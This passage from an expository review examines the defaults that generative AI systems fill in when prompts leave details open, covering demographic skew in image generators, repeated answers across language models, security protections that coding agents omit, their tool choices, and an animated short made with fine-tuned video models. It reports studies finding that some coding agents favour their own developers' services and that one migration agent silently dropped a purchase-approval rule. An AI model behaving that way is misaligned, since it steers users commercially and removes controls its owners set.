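The newest version improved on the oldest when compared with the workforce, but not when compared with an even split. The average shortfall of women relative to the workforce fell from 27.1 points to 20.4. The average distance from an even split was 28.9 points for the oldest version and 29.1 for the newest. The claim in the paper's title that newer models are not fairer fits the even-split comparison better than the workforce comparison.

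Real-world statistics are hard to use because a prompt rarely matches a statistical category. In the United States, about 29 percent of janitors and building cleaners are women, compared with 89 percent of maids and housekeeping cleaners, and the prompt "cleaner" could mean either. Gupta and Brown used a weighted figure of 46 percent. The models drew women in 8 to 20 percent of these pictures, which is too few by any of the three figures, but a model that drew women in 46 percent would have been harder to judge.

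Equal shares also require a list of categories. Balestri reports results for five ethnic groups and Gupta and Brown for six, so an even split would make 20 percent of people white in the first audit and about 17 percent in the second.

Neither kind of reference helps much with a single picture. If a hospital needs one picture of a doctor for a brochure, that picture can't reflect a 60 percent male share. A target share applies to the images a service produces across all its users, but each requester sees only one or a few of them. The third reference, the requester's own setting, applies to a single picture, but the system can use it only if somebody supplies it.

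### Who appears in current image models

Audits from 2023 found that an earlier generation of systems drew mostly men and white people. Luccioni and colleagues, for example, found this pattern across 150 occupations. Since then, the defaults have diverged. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) compared five generators on occupations such as chief executive, nurse and software engineer. SDXL Turbo and Grok-2 often drew mainly white people, while DALL·E 3 drew mainly Asian people and drew women in several roles where most of the others drew men. When the prompts asked for diversity, Grok-2 often replaced one default with another by drawing every chief executive, software engineer and teacher as a woman.

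The closed commercial systems may show somewhat less gender skew by job than the open ones. For the five most stereotyped jobs, Gupta and Brown found that 84.5 percent of the Stable Diffusion pictures showed men, compared with 68.5 percent of those from OpenAI's GPT-image-1. They treat the comparison as exploratory because they made only 20 pictures per job with the OpenAI system, from a single prompt. They also ran all the Stable Diffusion versions at a guidance weight of 7.5, which exaggerates the models' tendencies, so a different weight could have given different shares.

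Some defaults are added when a system rewrites the prompt before passing it to the image generator. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) documents the instructions built into several image systems and how they change short prompts. In one example, "a cab driver" became a paragraph about an experienced driver with sunlight on "his weathered face", a worn leather jacket and khaki trousers. A generator that follows this paragraph will draw a man, even if it would have drawn a woman from the original prompt.

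Alvero and colleagues found a default that appears even when the prompt specifies ethnicity and sex. For all 27 generators, both of their main software measures gave higher attractiveness scores to people drawn for "White" prompts than to people drawn for "Black" or "Nigerian" ones. To check whether the measures themselves favour white faces, the researchers also applied them to photographs. On one measure, the gap between white and Black people was 0.23 standard deviations in photographs and 0.61 in generated pictures. On the other, it was 0.38 and 0.74. A fixed preference in the software therefore can't account for the whole difference, though the software might still respond more strongly to the same flattering change in a white face than in a Black one.

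### Details that have no neutral value

Auditing one attribute at a time requires knowing in advance which attribute to check. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* proposes a more general test. Existing evaluations check whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for, which the paper calls a lower bound on quality. The paper adds an upper bound, which a picture exceeds when it contains things the prompt did not ask for. When these additions are attributes, the paper calls them attribute hallucinations. It contains no measurements but gives familiar examples, such as a request for "a wedding cake" that always yields a tall, white, tiered one.

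The doctor's age, like the doctor's clothing, is a hard case for this test because any realistic face looks some age. The system could leave the age open only by hiding the face or turning the doctor's back to the viewer, which would decide other details the user left open and spoil a scene about explaining a test result. Every usable picture therefore fails, so the test can't distinguish a generator that always draws 50-year-old doctors from one that varies their ages.

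The paper's account of objects works better, because a picture can leave an object out. A horse can appear without a rider, and a bowl of apples can contain only apples. It helps to separate optional details from compulsory ones. Leaving out an optional detail, such as a stethoscope, is a neutral choice. A realistic picture has no such neutral choice for compulsory details, such as age, the direction of the light and the height of the camera.

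A complaint about a compulsory detail has to concern many pictures at once. The paper's formal definition applies to one picture, but its examples describe what a prompt may "consistently" or "always" produce. A workable definition would count a compulsory detail as a problem when its values across many pictures are much more concentrated than they should be. For doctors' ages, that requires a reference distribution, so the definition still requires a choice between equal shares, the workforce and the clinic. Equal shares are especially awkward here, because nobody would want as many doctors aged 90 as aged 40.

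### Pictures from prompts that a model can't interpret

Defaults are easiest to see when the prompt gives the generator almost no usable information. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) studied what Midjourney draws in this situation. They call a picture a "default image" if it recurs, with small variations, across unrelated prompts. Their term is broader than "default" as used here, because it covers a whole composition and many prompts at once.

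Researchers wrote 130 prompts that Midjourney was unlikely to recognise but a real user might type. The prompts were of six kinds: invented names, misspelled words, web addresses, Finnish and Tagalog words, strings known to confuse language models, and abbreviations. Midjourney made four pictures for each prompt. Two of the researchers sorted the 520 pictures by eye and identified ten recurring default images, including a portrait of a woman with a bird in place of a hat. Adding a style such as cubism changed the look but kept the motif, while adding words the model recognised usually made the default image disappear.

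All 130 prompts used the same random seed, and so probably the same starting noise, which could explain part of the resemblance. When the researchers changed the seed, the pictures shared only some of their motifs. This is less of a problem in the second part of the study, because most of its pictures came from ordinary users with random seeds. The researchers collected 757,728 pictures from Midjourney's public chat channels, made from 189,432 prompts of at most 25 characters. They grouped pictures that looked alike and discarded any group whose prompts shared a word too often or had similar meanings.

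This left 4,715 groups containing about 4.8 percent of the pictures. Recurring motifs included portraits, intricate cityscapes, towns on floating islands and figures climbing endless stairs, and they varied between versions of Midjourney. None of the ten images from the first experiment appeared. The 4.8 percent is not an estimate of how common default images are on Midjourney, because the researchers excluded longer prompts, where they expect fewer default images, and because the figure depends on their similarity thresholds.

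Simonen and colleagues attribute default images to gaps in the training data. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they had no access to the data or the model. Midjourney returned a polished picture with no sign that it had failed to interpret the prompt.

### What language models write without a topic

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, ran a similar test on text. They gave 16 open language models 36 short openings that named no topic, such as "Actually," or a single punctuation mark, and collected 256,000 continuations. Another language model then labelled the topic of each continuation.

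The model families differed clearly in what they wrote. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1 percent of cases and mathematics in 24.6 percent. Meta's Llama models wrote literary text most often, though in only 9.1 percent of cases. The Chinese DeepSeek models produced religious text in 4.6 percent of cases, compared with less than 0.05 percent for GPT-OSS, and Alibaba's Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. Mathematics and programming were among the top five topics in every family. Some of the openings may have contributed to this. For example, "Let's break this down." doesn't mention a subject, but in the training data it probably comes before worked problems more often than poems.

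These topic defaults don't measure ability. GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2 percent of its texts, but Kwon and Zou note that it does not necessarily do worse than the other models on legal tests. The defaults also don't show what chatbot users would see, because the researchers removed the chat template, the formatting that marks a text as a user's message to an assistant. With the template in place, the models often responded to the same opening by asking what the user wanted to discuss, instead of writing an essay or a program.

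### Sameness across models

If different models share a default, a requester can't avoid it by switching products. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 language models 100 open-ended questions from real conversations and collected 50 answers per model to each question. They compared pairs of answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Texts with the same embedding have a similarity of 1. Answers from one model to one question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

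The difficulty is again choosing a baseline. Randomly paired answers, mostly to different questions, have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but even two people answering the same question would share its topic and vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026) therefore measured pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61.2 percent of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat ideas, but much of the raw similarity comes from answering the same question.

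Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted answers by content. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 percent of the 750 answers compared it to a river, though time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 subjects they tried. When they asked for something less predictable, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. They point out that people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be repeating a human default. A small trial with paid human writers didn't settle whether they are, because the researchers suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

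*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 23 open models with human answers to the same 390 prompts in 13 languages. The human answers, about three per prompt, came from an older collection of conversations that volunteers had written. Average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from two different models and 0.657 between answers from two different people. Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque.

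The comparison between different models and different people is the fairest of these, but the researchers checked it least. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. Cutting all answers to 500 characters hardly changed the gap between a single model and the human group, but Davey and colleagues did not repeat the check for different models. They defend comparing one model with several people by arguing that people usually hear from many others but consult the same model. This comparison is reasonable if the concern is variety in a whole society, but it doesn't show that a model repeats itself more than one person would if asked the same question 50 times.

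The figures also suggest that switching models brings more variety than asking the same model again. The effect can be much larger for pictures of people, where Gemini and GPT have opposite gender defaults.

### Whether requesters mind

None of these audits asked people who wanted a picture or a text whether the default suited them. Simonen and colleagues came closest. They showed 48 people four Midjourney pictures, each with a prompt, and asked them to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 7. For two of the pictures, the researchers had secretly replaced part of the prompt with a nonsense word before generating the image.

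| What the participants saw | Mean satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Picture made from the prompt shown | 4.6 |
| "Raven" replaced, with little visible change | 4.9 |
| "Leaves and flowers" replaced, with an obvious change | 2.6 |
| A default image for a prompt the model didn't recognise | 2.4 |

People disliked pictures that visibly failed to match the prompt, but the picture with the hidden replacement scored as well as the correct one. The study used one picture per condition, so the particular images could account for much of this result. The participants also hadn't written the prompts and had no use for the pictures. The study tested requests that the model failed to carry out, while most defaults concern details that nobody requested. A picture of a 50-year-old man in a white coat matches the prompt "a doctor", so a requester who would have preferred someone else may never notice that there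 was an alternative.

Ratings of text suggest that no single default could suit everyone. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each of several hundred answers and pairs of answers, and the judges often disagreed about which answer in a pair was better. Reward models, the networks that score outputs during preference training, matched the average human rating less closely on answers that people disagreed about. But these comparisons don't show whether the judges would have wanted a wider choice.

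A requester's satisfaction also doesn't measure how the result affects people who see it later. Alvero and colleagues had 570 people evaluate job applicants, and some participants first saw profiles with attractive AI-generated faces. Others saw only unedited photographs. Both groups then judged the same real candidates, with the same written qualifications. Participants who had seen the AI faces advanced 72.5 percent of these candidates to an interview, compared with 77.4 percent in the unedited group. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The researchers had picked eight AI faces with an average rating of 5.75 out of 7, higher than the average for any generator in their audit, so ordinary generated pictures may have a weaker effect or none.

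## Defaults in software written by coding agents

A coding agent told to "add sign-in to my app" has to decide which sign-in library or service to use, how to store passwords, how long users stay signed in, and how to respond to wrong passwords.

The choice of library depends heavily on the existing project. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, prompts such as "add user authentication" in several small starter projects. In a project built with Next.js, a JavaScript framework for web apps, the agent picked the sign-in library NextAuth.js 91 percent of the time. In a Python project, it always built sign-in itself from lower-level cryptographic packages. The agent's most common pick stayed the same across all five phrasings they tried.

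Safe practice is to store only a hash of each password, a scrambled value that can't be reversed, and to compute it with a slow function so that a thief can't test guesses quickly. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex each build the same app six times. Claude Code always installed bcrypt, a widely used password-hashing package, while Codex always used slow hashing functions that come with the programming language. Both choices are acceptable. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) found worse choices in snippets from several models. Many used SHA-256, a fast function that lets a thief test guesses quickly, and some didn't hash passwords at all.

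If an app's code doesn't limit how long a user stays signed in, the framework or browser determines it. Guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, recommends a fresh sign-in at least every 30 days for low-risk apps, and requires one every 24 hours, or after an hour of inactivity, for apps that need two forms of identification. For *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (2026), Singh, Mahajan and colleagues asked five AI coding assistants to build a small web app with registration and login. When the prompt didn't spell out security rules, the code consistently lacked protections in session management and password handling, and against repeated guessing.

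### Security settings that nobody mentioned

Ong and Vikati tested how Claude Code and Codex handle details that prompts leave out. In each of 12 sessions, an agent built an app with accounts, file uploads, search and an administrator's area from six successive prompts. The prompts specified features, such as a maximum file size, but left most security choices open. Ong and Vikati then ran 33 automatic tests, of which 25 checked stated requirements and eight checked protections that no prompt had requested. The agents passed about 40 percent of the tests for unrequested protections.

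| Protection that no prompt requested | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Replies don't reveal whether an account exists | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Uploads can't reach files outside their folder | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| The app rejects very weak passwords | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| The app slows or blocks repeated failed sign-ins | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| The app sends standard security instructions to browsers | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

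Most of these defaults are the same in every version of the app. Comparing several versions would therefore reveal the choice about weak passwords, which varies, but not the missing limit on failed sign-ins. Five programs that scan code for known mistakes also reported nothing in any session.

The frameworks' developers decided some of these details. Both agents scored 92 to 96 percent on the stated requirements in FastAPI, a Python framework, and 73 to 75 percent in Next.js. Ong and Vikati attribute about half of this gap to checks that FastAPI supplies automatically. But FastAPI also publishes a full description of an app's functions by default, and both agents left that on even after being prompted to prepare the app for production.

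Three repeats per agent and framework are too few to rank the agents. The study also contradicts itself on whether Codex's password hashing passed one of the tests, so small differences in score mean little. The protections that appeared in all 12 sessions or in none are firmer evidence.

Singh and colleagues' simplest prompt asked for a "production-ready" app, and a second version added the word "secure", but the code from both consistently omitted important protections. "Secure" is itself a coarse specification, since it leaves the agent to decide which protections the app needs. Pasting in detailed NIST guidance improved the results considerably. Supplying the guidance again and telling the assistant to audit and revise its code improved them further, though part of that gain may have come from having a second attempt.

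### Why these choices last

A coding agent's defaults are harder to change than an image generator's, because other code and data come to depend on them. A requester who dislikes the light in a generated picture can make another. Once an agent has installed a sign-in library, however, other parts of the app call it, the user table follows its format, and people create accounts. Even replacing the password-hashing function is awkward, because the app doesn't store the original passwords and usually has to wait for each user to sign in again before it can store a new hash.

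An agent's later choices also tend to follow its earlier ones. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) had agents write ten-file projects. The first file needed an outside service, such as a message queue, and four later files did unrelated jobs that other companies' services could do equally well. When an agent began with a service from its own developer or a closely tied company, that company's services accounted for up to 90.3 percent of the choices in the later files. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of the first choice, because an agent that independently preferred the same company for every job would also have a high percentage.

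Code written by agents lasts about as long as code written by people. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines that agents and people had added to 215 open-source projects, and found that developers did not change the agents' lines sooner. A re-analysis, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), found that agents' lines survived longer only under some ways of counting and only for agents that people supervised. Both studies count every line, including those that carry out explicit instructions, so they don't measure how long the details that agents chose themselves survive.

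A coding agent's choice can stay in the software without anyone having approved it. Catal and colleagues cite industry research in which developers did not always check AI-generated code before adding it to a project. Such choices are also harder to notice in software than in a picture, which a viewer sees all at once. An owner who tries a new sign-in page sees only that it works, and won't notice that it lacks a limit on failed attempts until somebody makes thousands of them.

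### The agent's usual toolkit

Ong and Vikati sent Claude Code 2,430 open-ended prompts, such as "i need a database, what should i use", none of which named a product. The prompts covered 20 categories of tool, including sign-in, and the agent ran on three Anthropic models in four starter projects. The researchers restored each project to its original state between prompts, and could identify a main pick in 2,073 responses.

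| Category | Most common pick | Share of picks |
|---|---|---|
| Automated testing and release | GitHub Actions | 94% |
| Payments | Stripe | 91% |
| Ready-made interface parts | shadcn/ui | 90% |
| Hosting | Vercel | 77% |
| Switches that turn features on and off | Custom code | 69% |
| Database | PostgreSQL | 58% |
| Sign-in | Custom code | 48% |
| Live updates | Custom code | 21% |

The agent's choices varied by project, which the averages don't show. It picked Vercel every time in two JavaScript projects but usually picked a rival, Railway, in the Python project, so Vercel's average was 77 percent. The 48 percent for sign-in also combines different results, since the agent nearly always used a library in the Next.js project and never did in the Python project.

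The study's headline result is that agents tend to write custom code rather than use existing tools. Custom code appeared in 12 of the 20 categories and made up 12 percent of all picks, but it was the top pick in only three: feature switches, sign-in and, narrowly, live updates. These figures don't support Ong's description of it, in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, as the top pick in 12 categories. Some of the custom-code picks are also doubtful. Claude Code extracted the picks from its own responses, and when Ong and Vikati checked 50 that it had labelled as custom code, about 80 percent were clear cases.

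Defaults can change quickly from one model to the next. For connecting JavaScript code to a database, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the tool Prisma 79 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 4.6 always picked Drizzle, a more recent tool. A developer who started two similar projects a few months apart could therefore get different database tools from the same prompt. Ong and Vikati think the newer models' training data explain the change, but they couldn't separate the effect of how often a tool appears in those data from the effect of how good it is.

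Ong and Vikati publish these studies through their company, Amplifying (2026), which sells developer-tool companies measurements of how often agents choose their products and advice on improving the results. Those companies have more reason to pay if they believe that agents control access to the market. Claims such as "Claude Code Is a New Gatekeeper" therefore call for more caution than the counts, which come with a detailed method and a public data set. The counts cover a few starter projects in early 2026, and agents may choose different tools in large existing codebases.

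### The same request in another language

A requester can also influence the choice of tools without meaning to. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, asked three agents the same 60 questions in English and in Chinese. One agent was Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, and the others ran models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai. None of the questions named a supplier, and only one mentioned a place, Asia.

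| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks from suppliers in China's domestic market, English | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| The same, Chinese | 19.8% | 25.8% | 30.5% |
| Top pick changed between languages | 30% | 47% | 61% |
| Top pick changed between two runs of the same prompt | 21% | 30% | 35% |

The last row is needed for comparison because some picks would have changed anyway. Switching language raised the rate of change by about 10 points for Claude and 26 for GLM. The agents mostly added Chinese suppliers to their answers and kept the Western ones, often by giving separate advice for customers inside and outside China.

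The language a developer writes in is reasonable evidence about where an app's users live. Google's service for phone notifications, for example, doesn't reach Android phones in China, so an agent that ignored the fact that a request was in Chinese could recommend something useless. But a Chinese-speaking developer in Toronto may be building for Canadians, and may not realise that the agent inferred the market from the language of the request.

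In English, all three agents in the same study most often recommended Clerk, a hosted service, for sign-in. That differs from February, when Claude Code most often wrote custom code, but the questions, projects and models differ too.

### When the model changes and the prompt doesn't

Developers also write prompts that run many times inside a finished product, such as the instructions for a travel assistant. The model has to meet any unstated requirement in such a prompt again for every customer, and after every model update. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how often models meet such requirements when explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, they collected 20 plausible requirements from real prompts, brainstorming by a language model and analysis of errors, keeping only those that human annotators considered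 important. Each test prompt stated ten of the 20, and automatic checks measured how often the outputs met all of them.

In 41.1 percent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement in at least 98 percent of its outputs. This figure was highest for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, at 70.7 percent. It was 22.9 percent for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning travellers about the weather. This suggests that an agent building a sign-in feature is more likely to produce a tidy login page without being told to than to include a rule for a rare event, such as a user losing access to their email.

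Unstated requirements were also more fragile. When Yang and colleagues switched between versions of a model, 5.9 percent of the unstated requirements lost more than 20 points of accuracy, almost twice the rate for stated ones. "Twice as likely" can sound more alarming than this, since about 94 percent did not suffer such a drop. But a developer may not notice the ones that do. If p is the chance that a single output both breaks a requirement and makes the problem noticeable, the number of outputs a developer must read to catch it with 95 percent probability is

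N = log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

If a rule matters in one output in five and the model breaks it in half of those, p is 0.1 and N is 29. If the developer recognises only half of the violations, N rises to 59.

Stating every requirement isn't a reliable remedy. Accuracy fell by as much as 19 percent as prompts included more requirements, because the models struggled to follow long lists and some requirements competed with each other. Yang and colleagues tried two programs, one that tested which requirements a model already met and left those out, and another that improved the prompt's wording. These methods raised accuracy by 4.8 percent on average over plainly stating every requirement.

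The models in these tests, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are old by now, and none worked as a coding agent. The exact percentages are out of date, but a developer who relies on a default still has no control over when an update changes it, as the switch from Prisma to Drizzle shows.

### How much detail helps

*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) tested how writing a more detailed specification affects the resulting code. Each of 72 people with training in software requirements used ChatGPT-4o to write one of two small Python programs. One program suggested meeting times within "typical working hours", and the other checked whether a set of requests could share limited resources. A third of the participants started straight away. Another third first filled in a simple template covering the goal, inputs, outputs and constraints. The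 rest first filled in a longer template that also asked for rules that must always hold, forbidden behaviour, unusual cases and ways to break ties. The researchers then ran 33 tests that the participants had not seen.

| | No template | Simple template | Detailed template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tests failed, out of 33 | 21.5 | 19.7 | 11.4 |
| Failure rate on rules that must always hold | 93% | 85% | 31% |
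| Failure rate on unsupported assumptions | 58% | 50% | 24% |
| Participants' estimate of their own pass rate | 23 points too high | 6 points too high | 22 points too low |

The simple template barely reduced failures, while the detailed one nearly halved them. The difference among the three groups was statistically significant in a direct comparison. In an adjusted model, the detailed template still roughly halved the expected failures, but this was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Participants who used the detailed template also had to think harder about the problem before starting, which may have helped as much as the extra text.

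A failed test doesn't always mean that the program was wrong, because Onagh and Nayebi based their tests partly on "plausible domain rules" that the task descriptions didn't state. A program that allowed meetings until six in the evening could fail a test with a five o'clock limit, even though both are typical ends to the working day. The experiment therefore partly measured how well participants and the model guessed the researchers' expectations. This is realistic, since a client's expectations are just as hidden from an agent.

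After the first round, the researchers added a requirement, such as no meetings starting after 15:00 on Fridays. This broke working behaviour in four of the 24 programs from the detailed group and in two of 24 from each of the other two groups. These eight cases are too few to show whether detailed specifications make later changes riskier.

Removing a detail from a problem sometimes improved the code. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) deleted one constraint from each of many programming problems and compared ten models' solutions before and after. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems, the share of correct solutions fell by an average of 11.8 percentage points. On 1,055 longer problems from programming contests, it fell by only 0.9 points, because the deletions repaired almost as many solutions as they broke.

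Akli and colleagues think a detail in a problem can lead a model to the wrong solution. One problem asked for the shortest trip that visits every city on a road network. The correct answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest path between two cities. The original text included an upper limit on road lengths and a warning about very large numbers. With both present, a model subtracted the longest single road instead and answered 14, when the correct answer was 11. When the researchers deleted the limit, the model used the right method. The researchers think the limit and the warning together triggered a memorised shortcut that works only for some networks.

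This account fits the example, but the evidence that such cases are systematic is weak. That evidence consists of 47 instances in which deleting a constraint or making the wording vaguer helped at least two models and harmed none. Across the ten models, the two kinds of edit repaired 705 solutions and broke 817. If those repairs and breakages had fallen at random across the contest problems, roughly 65 instances would have met the same test. Small changes in wording clearly alter what models write, but the count of 47 doesn't show that particular details mislead models in general.

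The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Onagh and Nayebi's participants added rules that appeared nowhere else in the task. In the contest problems, worked examples and format descriptions often repeat what the deleted line stated, so deleting it may not have left the detail unspecified. The short HumanEval problems contain little such repetition, and even the strongest models Akli and colleagues tested lost almost 10 points on them. For the sign-in brief, a sentence limiting failed attempts supplies something the agents otherwise leave out, while another sentence asking for clean code probably adds little.

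### Rules that exist only in the old program

Sometimes the agent has a complete specification and still leaves parts of it out. Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026), in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, used Claude Code to move 12 features of a management system for shopping malls from Visual Basic 6, a discontinued language, to C#. The agent could read all the relevant old code, and the prompt told it to migrate the feature. Alves, who maintained the old system, had listed 331 business rules and database operations in these features and checked whether the new code preserved each one. It preserved 70 percent overall, but the share fell from 92 percent in simple features to 81 percent in medium ones and 47 percent in the two most complex.

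Of the 100 failures, 94 were omissions and six were faulty implementations. The agent kept rules that were explicit in the old code, such as a check that a new type of consumption, like water or gas, doesn't reuse an existing identifier. It often lost rules that took effect indirectly. For example, one screen in the old version loaded only brands with a number above zero, which kept invalid records out of the list. This filter was in the form's code, separate from the main rules for brands, and the new version didn't have it.

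Another omission changed who had authority over spending. In the old system, if approval levels were switched on, a purchase request stayed pending until the people responsible approved it, and the program could email them to ask. The new version saved every request as open and sent no email. A demonstration of the new screen would have looked fine, because requests went through.

The old program had already settled these rules, so they were not strictly open details. The effect is the same for the owner, though, because the agent replaced a decision somebody had once made with its own simpler one. This could also happen in the sign-in example if the existing app hides closed accounts through a filter in one old form and the agent writes a new login that checks only the password.

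The migration was a hard test because the agent worked in a single pass of about five minutes per feature, with no feedback from a person. Feedback, or a review of the agent's plan, might have recovered some of the lost rules, but only if the reviewer knew they existed. A second engineer who checked the 160 business rules agreed with Alves on 93 percent of them, so the overall result doesn't depend on one person's judgement.

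### Whether agents' picks shape the market

Ong argues that agents' defaults reinforce themselves. A popular tool appears often in training data, so agents recommend it, more developers adopt it, and their projects become training data for later models. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) warns of a similar loop and adds that people without expertise may trust the default too readily. Ong acknowledges that nobody at Amplifying has measured the whole loop. How often an agent picks a tool in a test doesn't measure the tool's market share, and the move from Prisma to Drizzle suggests that newer tools can displace established ones. A separate concern is that agents may make the market shift more suddenly when a new model arrives.

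Coding agents may favour the companies that make them. Catal and colleagues tested ten models whose developers sell services for programmers or have close ties to companies that do, and compared them with three models without such ties. Across 20 tasks, six of the ten chose services from their developer or a company tied to it significantly more often than the three independent models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. When the models worked as agents, the largest gap was 39.2 points. In Ong and Vikati's bilingual study, Claude Code recommended Anthropic in all 60 of its answers about which language model to build on. Neither result shows that a company intended this, since a model may have been trained on more of its own developer's documentation.

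Developers can avoid an agent's defaults by naming the tools they want. Ong gives the example of a single line in a project's instruction file, "Use Zustand for state", which determines how an app keeps track of its data on screen. This takes little effort and works for developers who already have a preference. It helps less when someone types "add sign-in to my app" because they don't know the options, and that person is also the least likely to notice an unsuitable choice.

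Tool companies can use the same files. Ong advises them that instructions in a popular starter template will steer every project copied from it. A developer who starts from such a template may write nothing about sign-in, but the agent will still be following someone else's explicit choice.

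## Layouts, rough animation and game frames in production

Professional productions usually give a model much more than a caption or a one-line brief. An animator can supply a drawn and timed performance, and a game can supply a finished frame, but even these inputs leave details for the model to fill in. Professionals know what they want and look closely at what they get, so their productions show which of these details people reject and how much work it takes to change them.

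### "Dear Upstairs Neighbors"

"Dear Upstairs Neighbors" is an animated short film about Ada, a young woman whose noisy neighbours keep her awake until she starts to hallucinate. Connie He, who had worked at Pixar, directed the film, and professional animators made it with researchers at Google DeepMind. It previewed at the Sundance Film Festival in 2026 and later screened at Tribeca.

The fullest account of the production is Google's *How animators and AI researchers made 'Dear Upstairs Neighbors'*. Google is describing its own products, since it makes the two models used in the film, Veo for video and Imagen for still pictures, and the article also promotes a Veo feature that film-makers can use. No Film School's *Exploring the Hybrid AI and Animation Workflow Behind This Standout Short* contains an interview with He, who describes the same process but is not a neutral source either.

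The artists made many decisions before they began producing shots. He drew the storyboards, which fixed the story and the order of events. The production designer, Yingzong Xin, designed Ada and painted concept art for each part of the film, with cool colours for the bedroom and rough neon paint for the hallucinations. Xin also set rules for cases that no drawing showed. For example, Ada's puff of hair and her messy bun must always form part of her outline and never cover her face, whichever way she turns.

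The researchers then built tools that let the artists fine-tune Veo and Imagen, which means training the models further on a small set of new examples, in this case the film's own artwork. Fine-tuning changed the models' defaults. Google reports that the tuned Veo picked up the paintings' two-point perspective as well as their colours and textures. It also handled Ada's hair better than a solid 3D model could, because a solid model breaks Xin's rule from some angles, while Veo shifted the shapes as the head turned so that the outline stayed right. The example pictures conveyed the rule well enough for Veo to draw the hair at angles nobody had specified.

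When the team gave the fine-tuned model only text, the results looked like Ada but moved in ways Google describes as "random, uncontrolled, and often bizarre". One set of paintings can teach a model how a character looks throughout a film, but the character's performance differs in every shot, and a caption can't practically specify the rhythm of sleepy fingers on a keyboard or the moment an expression changes.

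Style could also slip when the team skipped the tuning. For a hallucination of a howling dog, they asked an untuned version of Veo to animate one of Xin's paintings. The first result was too photorealistic, apparently because a single painting influenced the style less than the model's defaults did. The team then switched to the tuned version.

To control movement, the animators stopped describing it and made rough animation instead. Some made simple 3D animation in Maya, and others drew 2D animation in TVPaint. The models then turned these rough videos into finished ones with the same motion. He told No Film School that the team didn't rely on text prompts, and that its tools included ControlNets, add-on networks that make a generator follow a drawing or a depth map.

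The tools had a setting for how closely to follow the rough animation and how much to improvise. This is useful because a rough animation mixes decisions with placeholders. The timing of a blink may be exactly what the animator wants, while the blocky hair is only a placeholder. Following the input too closely reproduces the blocky hair, but following it too loosely loses the blink, so no single setting is right for both. It therefore also helps to be able to treat parts of the picture differently.

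The team also built tools for editing part of a shot. In one shot, the supervising animator, Cassidy Curtis, made rough 3D animation, and the researcher Erika Lu fine-tuned a Veo model to finish it. The outline of Ada's hair still needed improvement, so Lu drew a rough mask where hair was missing and had Veo generate an extra tuft there, leaving the rest of the shot unchanged. Without such a tool, the team would have had to regenerate the shot to correct the hair, risking changes to details that everyone already liked.

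The artists and researchers found these problems in dailies, the meetings where a film crew reviews its current shots. Google reports that every shot went through several rounds of comments and that none of the final shots came from a single generation. According to He, the team sometimes responded with a paintover, in which an artist paints the correction directly onto a frame, and sometimes with a new tool. In the last step, Veo enlarged the shots to 4K, the resolution of a large cinema picture, by adding fine detail. The researchers adjusted it in response to the artists' criticism until the detail suited the painted style.

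Google illustrates the process with shots that turned out well. It mentions "hilarious bloopers" and unexpected solutions that the team liked, but doesn't count either, so the account doesn't show how often the team kept details the models had added on their own. The account is better evidence of what the team found insufficient, because a company promoting its video model has little reason to exaggerate how badly text prompts controlled it.

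### A game frame as a specification

DLSS is a family of AI features for video games that NVIDIA, the maker of most gaming graphics cards, first released in 2018. Versions before DLSS 5 calculated pixels or whole frames that the graphics card had no time to render. DLSS 5, which NVIDIA announced and released in 2026, changes how the rendered picture looks.

A game engine computes each frame from the shapes, textures, animation and lights that artists have made. At 60 frames a second, it has about 16 milliseconds for each one, so studios simplify things such as hair and skin. DLSS 5 takes the finished frame and adds finer lighting and surface detail. For instance, light shines through a character's ears, and the shadow under a chin gets darker.

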